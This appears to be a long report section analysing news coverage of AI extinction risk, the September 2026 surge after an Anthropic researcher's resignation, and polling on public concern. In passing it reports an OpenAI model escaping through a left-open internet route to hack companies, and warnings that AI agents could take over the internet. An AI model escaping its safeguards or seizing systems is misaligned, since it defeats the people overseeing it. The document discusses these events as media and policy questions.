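But several of the people who gave the warning were industry leaders. According to New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin*, 12% of the articles in the British study mentioned Musk. Some of those must have been about his cars, but technology reporters knew who he was. Reporters who rely on industry sources can therefore still write about extinction, but their coverage depends on what people in the industry are talking about.

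That version fits the record fairly well. Extinction was in the news in May 2023, when Hinton left Google and the heads of three AI companies signed a statement about it. It was less prominent in 2024, when the companies were talking about new models, and returned in September 2026 with warnings from inside Anthropic. Veiga, the business writer who explained those warnings for the Associated Press, followed the usual business-desk practice of reporting what the chief executive said. Near the top of his article, he reported that Amodei thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

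Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and the British study is eight years old. A useful test would be to count the sources in extinction stories from different years and see whether the number rises and falls with statements from company staff.

### Distrust of the people selling AI

A reporter might also ignore a warning that looks like advertising. By June 2023, CJR was describing a "credibility problem" among industry leaders, whom critics accused of exaggerating the threat to look both powerful and responsible. It quoted a tweet by Emily Bender, who suggested unmasking these leaders like the monsters in *Scooby-Doo*.

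The suspicion that these warnings are a sales pitch is reasonable, but it can't explain why they got so little coverage before 2023. Hawking, Bostrom and Russell had no AI system to sell. Musk helped found OpenAI, but he made his most famous remark about AI risk in 2014, a year before it was founded. Distrust doesn't seem to have reduced coverage much since 2023. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), a campaigner against AI complained that companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage these predictions get. Journalists who think the warnings are a sales pitch can still write about them, and a count of mentions includes those articles.

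### Protest and party politics

Unlike climate change, AI risk has had no mass marches. *Effective AI Outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the science of climate change was clear for decades before governments acted, and that movements got them to act. It says movements such as Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion led to policies such as the Paris Agreement of 2015, but those two movements didn't begin until 2018.

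There is better evidence that protest affects coverage. Schäfer and his colleagues found that international campaign groups were among the stronger influences on climate news. Coverage reached a record in 2019, when millions of people marched, but it was already high in 2007, long before those marches. People also have to hear about a danger before they protest against it, so a subject with little coverage will usually have a small protest movement.

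Party conflict also increases coverage, because a politician who attacks an opponent gives reporters an easy new story, as Trump often did on climate change in his first term. AI risk has never divided the parties like this. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both want to stop superintelligence, and their agreement makes a good story once but doesn't give reporters a new argument to cover every week. However, pandemics and earthquakes get plenty of coverage without party conflict.

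### Barten's explanation

Barten thought many attempts to spread the warning failed because the message was hard to convey and the messengers weren't skilled enough. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the Centre for Future Generations and two partners, describes three psychological reasons why the message might be hard to convey. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They underestimate how quickly something grows if it keeps doubling. They also can't connect extinction to anything in their own lives, whereas most people can picture losing a job. *From catastrophic to concrete* concludes that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation.

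These are obstacles to belief and action, and a newspaper can print something its readers don't believe. They may affect coverage indirectly, because editors face them too. Barten's own experience supports him a little. His Observatory later reported placing four pieces with *TIME* and about 35 elsewhere, in six countries. If a small organisation could do that by working at it, editors weren't refusing the subject, and some of the lack of coverage may have come from a shortage of good articles. But those pieces appeared after Barten founded the Observatory in 2021, and many of them probably after ChatGPT's release, when placing an article about AI was much easier.

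### What September 2026 rules out

The surge in September 2026 is a useful test, because most of the supposed obstacles were still there when it happened.

| Supposed obstacle | Had it gone by September 2026? |
|---|---|
| No visible disaster | Partly. Models had hacked real companies, but nobody had died |
| No summit or scientific panel | Partly. AI had both, but neither started the surge |
| Experts disagreed | No, though many of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him |
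| It sounded like science fiction | No |
| Reporters relied on companies | No, but company staff were now giving the warning |
| The companies had something to sell | No. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares |
| No mass movement or party conflict | Partly. People were protesting against data centres |
| The message was hard to convey | Partly. Coxon put it in a few plain words |

Science fiction, distrust and expert disagreement were all still obstacles when coverage surged, so none of them can have been enough to prevent it alone. This counts against them as main explanations. Coverage also surged without the public seeing deaths first, so Musk was too pessimistic when he told the governors in 2017 that people wouldn't react until robots were killing people in the street.

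The explanation based on reporters' sources fits best. Technology and business reporters still called the same companies, but this time some people there said their product might kill everyone. Coxon's resignation was also an event with a date, a named person and a sacrifice, which gave it the news values the argument had always lacked.

Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, had a simpler explanation. She told Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, that the posts got so much attention "because these kinds of things always do". But when Sharma warned in February that the world was in peril, the press stopped covering him within days. Deep fears about machines may be necessary for a story like this to spread, but they can't explain the timing, because people had the same fears in February.

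In *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation* (McKibben, 2026), the climate campaigner Bill McKibben credited both "a few kids in the AI industry", whom he thanked for their courage, and the people who had fought data centres over water, noise and land. He had taken part in that campaign, so he may overrate it. His account is a plausible explanation of why politicians responded, but it is less convincing for the news coverage. A man who says his colleagues expect to kill everyone would interest a television producer even if there were no local protests.

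Coxon's resignation is only one case, so it can show that coverage didn't require a disaster, but not which of the other changes was responsible. Much else had changed in the months before he resigned, including the models' break-outs and the anger about data centres, and then Hubinger quickly backed him. We can't observe what would have happened in September without Hubinger's reply. Leike's and Sharma's warnings offer some comparison, but they were vaguer and came at quieter times, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause.

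The September wave of coverage wasn't the first sudden one. In October 2025, Kurtz was already asking why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI". His main examples were opinion articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which no resignation or hack had prompted. That wave faded. To explain the September wave by its special features, one would need to check that the waves that faded lacked them.

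### The fall in climate coverage

Climate change has nearly everything that AI risk was said to lack: victims, a yearly summit, a scientific panel, broad agreement among experts, a protest movement, party conflict and specialist reporters. Coverage of climate change has still dropped steeply since 2021, so these advantages are not enough to keep coverage from falling.

Summits and specialists may still keep climate coverage from falling very far. Even after the decline, climate change seems to get several times as many stories as existential risk from AI. This is consistent with summits and specialists sustaining a minimum level of coverage while other things cause the peaks. The institutional explanations were not meant to account for peaks like the one Coxon's resignation caused. They better explain why the warnings of 2014 and 2017 led to so little lasting coverage.

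Novelty could explain the coverage of both subjects. It was new for an Anthropic researcher to say that AI could kill everyone and for the researcher's own colleagues to agree, whereas a study showing that the climate is still warming is important but familiar. If novelty is the main cause, coverage of extinction risk should fade too, unless lawmakers or AI companies keep creating events to report. By early December 2026, the bills in Congress had provided such events for about three months, which is too short a time to test this explanation.

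The two subjects also compete for reporters' attention, and some climate journalists were quick to take up AI risk. Andy Revkin, who has written about climate change for decades, had taken up the resignation by 9 September, telling subscribers that they needed to "dig in on this" whether they cared about climate change or something else. Five days later the Society of Environmental Journalists included *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* in its list of headlines (SEJ, 2026). The passage it chose was far more specific than anything Musk had offered, describing a bioweapon attack, a drone war and a slower ending in which AI hoards the world's resources and leaves people without food or medicine.

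In October, Chico Harlan explicitly presented AI and climate change as competing threats in The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). The introduction describes both as frightening and caused by humans, and says that AI "has raced to the forefront of the global conversation". He was right about that, but AI's extinction risk did not push climate change out of the news. Most of the fall in climate coverage happened between 2021 and 2024, when AI extinction risk was a very small part of the news.

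People who worry about one threat don't always worry about the other. McKibben hoped that politicians might now take both seriously, and pointed out that in forty years of the climate fight, no industry had asked to slow down. On Fox News, by contrast, Coxon agreed with Trump that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed", according to Bode (2026) in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*.

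### Was the thin coverage a mistake?

Some critics reject this section's assumption so far that the lack of coverage needs an excuse. They think editors were right to ignore the warning and should have kept ignoring it.

The political scientist John Mueller gives a historical reason in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026). After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving inevitably towards a nuclear war. Mueller thinks the fear of AI belongs with these predictions. Predictions of the end of the world have all been wrong so far, so editors had some reason to ignore new ones.

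That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because people can only ever look back on extinction warnings that failed, whether the risk was small or quite large. The predicted war also did come, and it killed tens of millions of people in Europe. The prediction was exaggerated, but a newspaper that ignored it would not have served its readers well.

In *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), Bremmer objected that the risks in the headlines may not be the ones worth worrying about. *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026), from GZERO Media, the company he founded, describes the alternative, that AI makes it easier for humans to start a catastrophe they can't control. Such a catastrophe could still be existential, for example if someone used AI to make a disease that killed nearly everyone, and many of the people who worry about superintelligence worry about that too.

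Philip Ball, a science writer, thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but that journalists failed to test their claims. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the recent hack by an OpenAI model. Ball would have asked whether he had any stronger evidence. He also cites Melanie Mitchell, who said the model got out because OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left it a route to the internet. Reporters wrote that the model had "gone rogue", which made the company's carelessness sound like the model's decision. This criticism of the language is fair, but it offers less reassurance about the risk, because the warnings are partly about careless companies.

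*We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. The history doesn't support this, since Turing, Wiener and Good worried about machines taking control before there was an AI industry, and Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford. AI companies adopted the idea later and gave it more publicity.

Karl Bode, who writes about the technology industry, is much harsher. He thinks the warnings help the companies by making software look more capable and drawing attention away from executives' choices, and help news organisations get clicks without challenging anyone powerful. He points out that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and offered no evidence. Bode also accuses the press of telling people that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone, though Coxon's best-known posts don't mention consciousness.

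Several other writers suspect the industry's motives. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, connects the predictions to the companies' need for investment, and Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks they draw attention away from data centres and military AI. If the predictions do distract from present harms, stories about extinction should displace stories about those harms. About seven times as many AI articles from 2022 to 2024 described harms to society, such as job losses and deception, as described existential risk, so this had not happened on any large scale. Experiments on readers haven't found that the predictions distract them either. But no one has counted the stories that newspapers left out in September 2026.

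Weiss-Blatt complains that reporters quote the warnings without saying where they come from. She wants them to ask who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for it. Two overlapping movements, the rationalists around LessWrong and the effective altruists, developed many of the arguments, and a few very rich donors paid for much of the work. She notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. This information would help readers, but they would still need to know whether the arguments are sound, since rich donors can fund sound arguments too.

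She also believes that the press overemphasizes extinction. A June 2023 *TIME* cover with "THE END OF HUMANITY" in capitals supports her view, but such covers are memorable partly because they are rare. The article counts are evidence against it, because the months she describes fall within the period when only 2% to 3% of AI articles mentioned existential risk.

People who think the press failed have a different idea of what news is for. In 2022, Mecklin told a climate journalism project that newspapers should cover existential threats first, because the other issues won't matter without a civilisation. Two years earlier, he had said that his magazine gave about 40% of its attention to nuclear weapons and 40% to climate change. His argument also applies to AI if the risk is real, and an editor doesn't have to believe that it is. Even a 1% chance of extinction would be a bigger danger than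 nearly anything else in the paper, which would justify assigning a reporter to find out whether 1% is reasonable.

Editors usually reply that they print what they can verify, and nobody can verify a prediction about machines that don't exist. This is a real difficulty, but newspapers accept it when they report forecasts of sea levels in 2100. They can report those forecasts responsibly because climate scientists publish models that other scientists can check. Hubinger's 10% estimate had no published model to support it. Ball was right that few journalists asked Hubinger how he had reached the number, and his answer would have been worth printing whether or not it was impressive.

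People who fear extinction from AI and people who find the idea ridiculous could both want reporters to ask how it would happen and keep asking after the first answer. Readers mostly didn't get such reporting in 2014 or in 2026. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, concluded that the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". He had also written about AI journalism in February, and according to a reader's letter in The Irish Times, *AI community overlooks philosophical assumptions, AI explains* (2026), he thought that many sceptics and many alarmists knew little about the technology and were using it to talk about something else.

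## Did the warnings change what people think?

In experiments, a single article or video about extinction from AI makes people think it is more likely for at least a few minutes. Polls are harder to interpret. Americans were no more concerned about AI ending humanity in mid-2025 than in spring 2023, but by September 2026 concern had risen a lot among liberals and not at all among conservatives. Few voters count AI among the most important issues, and those who think it will probably wipe out humanity are hardly more likely than other voters to do so.

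### Agenda-setting

In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. Researchers now call this agenda-setting. The more coverage an issue gets, the more important the public thinks it is.

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested whether news coverage influences which issues people consider important during the American presidential campaign of 1968. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, and compared the answers with the news those voters could read and watch. The two rankings of issues matched almost perfectly. That doesn't show whether the news influenced the voters, because editors also print what they think readers care about. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder addressed this problem in the early 1980s by editing television news.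 People who watched a week of bulletins with extra stories about weak American defences came to think that defence mattered more.

Agenda-setting doesn't require anyone to believe what they read. After months of stories about extinction, a reader could decide that AI is a very important subject but that the pessimists are wrong, or could believe the warnings and still care more about the rent. Pollsters therefore measure importance separately from belief. Gallup (2026), for example, asks Americans every month, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"

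The theory gives little reason to expect that the extinction warnings before September 2026 had much effect. If 10% of news stories mentioned AI and 2.8% of those mentioned existential risk, then only about one news story in 350 mentioned both.

### The Observatory's surveys

In a study that Otto summarised in March 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested how such a story affects the people who see it. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that finds people to answer surveys, and showed each of ten groups of 50 a different item. Three items were videos: a "last warning" from Musk, a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN segment on Hawking. The other seven were articles, four from American outlets and three from Dutch newspapers.

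Participants answered the same questions before and after. They ranked the events that could cause human extinction in the next century, and the Observatory counted a person's awareness as higher if they moved AI up the list or added it. By that measure, awareness rose in an average of 40% of participants, ranging from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest. Participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and the average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

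Those are large changes for one article or clip, but the design probably exaggerates them. Otto describes no control group that saw something unrelated. Some people would have changed their answers anyway after thinking about the question for longer, and others could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The awareness measure inflates the effect further because it counts every increase as a success and every decrease as no effect. The average probability is the better measure because it includes people who became less worried.

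The Observatory didn't check how long the change lasted. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. At that rate, a rise of three or four points would remain. One commenter, Peter Wildeford, warned that Prolific's participants are more liberal and better educated than the public, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

Videos worked better than articles, and the CNN segment seems to have done especially well. Geoffrey Miller suggested this was because people regard Hawking as a genius. Jakub Kraus replied that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking but had an unremarkable effect, and that most of the CNN segment is an interview with James Barrat, the documentary-maker who wrote *Our Final Invention*. With 50 people per item, chance alone could produce gaps of ten points or more, so the study can't show which messenger is best.

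### Do extinction headlines distract people from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a much larger test in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. It consisted of three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi could compare these groups, which the Observatory couldn't do.

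Researchers tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Headlines about extinction made participants more afraid of it, but no less concerned about biased decisions or lost jobs. Participants remained much more worried about those harms than about a catastrophe.

This is good evidence that the complaint is wrong about readers. It's weaker evidence about editors and politicians, because front pages and committee hearings have limited room, while people can worry about several things at once. The participants also read only a few headlines for a study, which is very different from watching two weeks of alarming television.

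### One question from 2023 to 2026

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable polls about AI over several years are rare. The most useful series on extinction comes from YouGov. On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter reached the news, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would bring about "the end of the human race". It has repeated the question several times.

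| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov ran the second poll to check the first, which had asked people about machines overtaking human intelligence and about the "profound risks" in the pause letter just before the question about extinction. In the second poll, YouGov moved or dropped those earlier questions, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and got the same 46% from a new sample of 1,000.

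The check also showed that "somewhat concerned" can mean very little. A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. More people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46%) than about humanity ending for any reason (43%), even though the second possibility includes the first. According to YouGov, people are more likely to say they are concerned when a question names a cause. So we can't learn much from the 46% figure alone, but a change in it over time could still be meaningful.

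Climate change was on the same list, and 52% were concerned that it would end the human race. That is only six points more than for AI, although newspapers had published far more about climate change for years. People evidently don't need much news coverage to worry about dangerous machines.

YouGov (2023) found that concern fell by three points between April and November 2023, even though Hinton left Google, the heads of three AI companies signed the extinction statement and governments met at Bletchley Park during that time. Concern may have been unusually high in the April polls because they came so soon after the pause letter, but the much greater publicity that followed did not raise it further.

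It was lower still in March 2025 and then partly recovered, according to YouGov (2025). The June survey had a margin of error of about four points, so some of that recovery may be due to chance.

Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the newest figures, from September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Since roughly a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal, the rise among liberals alone would add about five points to the national figure.

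The warnings can't be the whole explanation, because conservatives had the chance to hear them too. Party loyalty probably matters, since Trump has dismissed the warnings and promoted the industry, and people tend to take cues from politicians they support. The split was similar when people were asked about AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious in a poll of 18–21 September.

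Nor do two readings three years apart show when liberals changed their minds. Other polls suggest that worry about AI was growing well before Coxon resigned:

- Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), from a survey in June, reports rising concern about AI in daily life and about job losses.
- Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 64% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier.
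- Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported for Gallup that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than the year before.

None of these three is about extinction, but a liberal who had grown angry with AI companies over jobs or schools might well have given YouGov a gloomier answer about extinction too.

### The polls of September 2026

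Several pollsters asked about the danger in the weeks after Coxon's posts, using differently worded questions. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Reports rounded the total of 63% up to "about two-thirds".

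*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reaches its majority only by including people who called the risk moderate, and they are not obviously terrified. Landymore also reported that 22% saw a very small risk or none. About half of the public thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This can't be read as a 27-point rise from YouGov's 46% in 2023, because YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, and it is much easier to be concerned about something that could potentially threaten it. The ten-point gap between Politico's poll and Quinnipiac's doesn't show that fear rose in late September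 either.

Poll results depend on the available answers as much as on the wording. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% favored the pause and 31% opposed it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Many of the people who chose Politico's pause would presumably have chosen a middle option if offered one.

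Support for slowing AI dates back to at least April 2023, when YouGov asked about a six-month pause in three different ways and found between 57% and 61% in favour each time. An earlier poll that month had found 69% in favour.

Quinnipiac repeated one question from before the resignation. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Three weeks of extinction stories had apparently made no difference to that view. But the question covers only daily life, and a person can find a chatbot useful and still fear what later systems might do.

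Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Many of those who said they were concerned about survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments rather than the loss of control that Coxon and Hubinger described.

### Concern and priority

The clearest evidence on whether voters treat AI as a priority comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

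By subtraction, about 2% of voters expected extinction and put AI in their top two priorities. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures uncertain, but believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a priority.

"Don't care" is a bit harsh, since voters could name only two issues. Still, it is very odd to expect the end of humanity and rank it below two other problems. Perhaps many of the 27% didn't expect it in their lifetimes, or had never thought about the question before. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. Jain gave the example of abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt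 Republicans until it happened. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would shift opinion on AI in the same way.

The September warnings didn't make AI a top issue for voters in the midterm elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in late October that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. A separate AP-NORC poll put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, EconoTimes, 2026). AI may still have risen from a low position among voters' priorities.

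In March 2026 the Iran war took up 10.5% of American news coverage, about the same share that AI gets all year round. The war became a leading issue for voters and AI did not, so the amount of coverage can't be all that matters. Stories about a war nearly all concern the same danger, which isn't true of AI stories. People also learn about some issues without the news, such as inflation, which they notice when they buy groceries. Inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years and reached a new high in early October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026).

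In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They rated the use of AI a less important problem than climate change, war, mental health or unemployment, according to *From catastrophic to concrete*. Yet AI got about five times as much news coverage as climate change that year.

Two months later, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Climate change got 34% and AI 16%, both far behind nuclear war. Most of climate change's lead came from Democrats, who chose it more often than AI, by 56% to 12%. Republicans chose AI more often, by 18% to 12%. The question is about likelihood rather than priority, but its limit of three answers made respondents choose among threats, which YouGov's regular question doesn't.

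Gallup's polling, like Yale's, shows that concern about climate change held up while news coverage fell. Jones (2026), in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, reported for Gallup in April that 44% of Americans worried about it a great deal, close to the record of 46% in 2020. Agenda-setting theory would predict that less coverage makes people think climate change is less important, which is different from worrying about it less. Still, the climate figures should discourage anyone who hopes to raise concern about AI simply by getting more articles published.

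### Should campaigners talk about extinction at all?

In November 2025 Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors argued in *From catastrophic to concrete* that campaigners should mostly stop warning the public about extinction and talk instead about jobs, children and mental health. They fear extinction too, but they think the message doesn't work.

Trippenbach and his co-authors argue that when the public doesn't think an issue is important, officials and lobbyists largely decide what happens. The AI industry has plenty of lobbyists, so campaigners need voters to care. They say three years of prominent extinction warnings failed to mobilise people, and cite as evidence how few searched the web for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

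The researchers also tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers think the wish to avoid thoughts of death is a large part of the reason. If so, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would get attention at first but be rejected soon afterwards.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample, and Trippenbach and his co-authors credit it with changing opinion. They answer that nuclear war wasn't abstract to viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Their reply is fair, but it implies that people can face a message about mass death if they can picture it.

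The argument's weakest step is the claim that the warnings were prominent for three years. The statements by famous people were prominent, but ordinary AI stories rarely mentioned existential risk. Most people rarely saw the message, so it can't have mobilised many of them, whatever its psychological faults. The message test avoids this problem, but a survey only shows what people say might move them, not whether they would go to a protest.

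Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried more about present harms than about extinction, as Trippenbach would expect. But extinction headlines increased fear of extinction, as the Observatory's items did, so people don't simply reject the message. Those headlines also didn't reduce concern about present harms, so campaigners may not have to choose between the two.

The prediction about dismissal faced a harder test in September 2026 and did badly. Coxon's message was a very blunt reminder of death, and people shared it very widely. Weeks later, most Americans still told Quinnipiac they were concerned. In early October, most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026), and 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial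 intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Politicians had responded within days, before any mass movement existed.

The prediction about mobilisation was more accurate. Voters still went into the midterms thinking mainly about costs and healthcare. The AI issue that brought out protesters was a concrete one, data centres. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community. Trippenbach and his co-authors had emphasised other concrete harms, but data centres, which are noisy and might raise electricity bills, fit their theory very well.

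Even if concrete harms mobilise people better, the resulting laws may do little to reduce the risk of extinction. A law that keeps chatbots away from children could satisfy worried parents without stopping a company from training a superintelligence. Restrictions on data centres are more relevant, because AI developers need the computing power, but if a town blocks a data centre, the company may just build it in the next county. Trippenbach and his co-authors expect everyday worries to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for broader regulation. That could happen, but someone would still have to explain to voters why broader regulation was necessary, and the explanation would include the risk of extinction.
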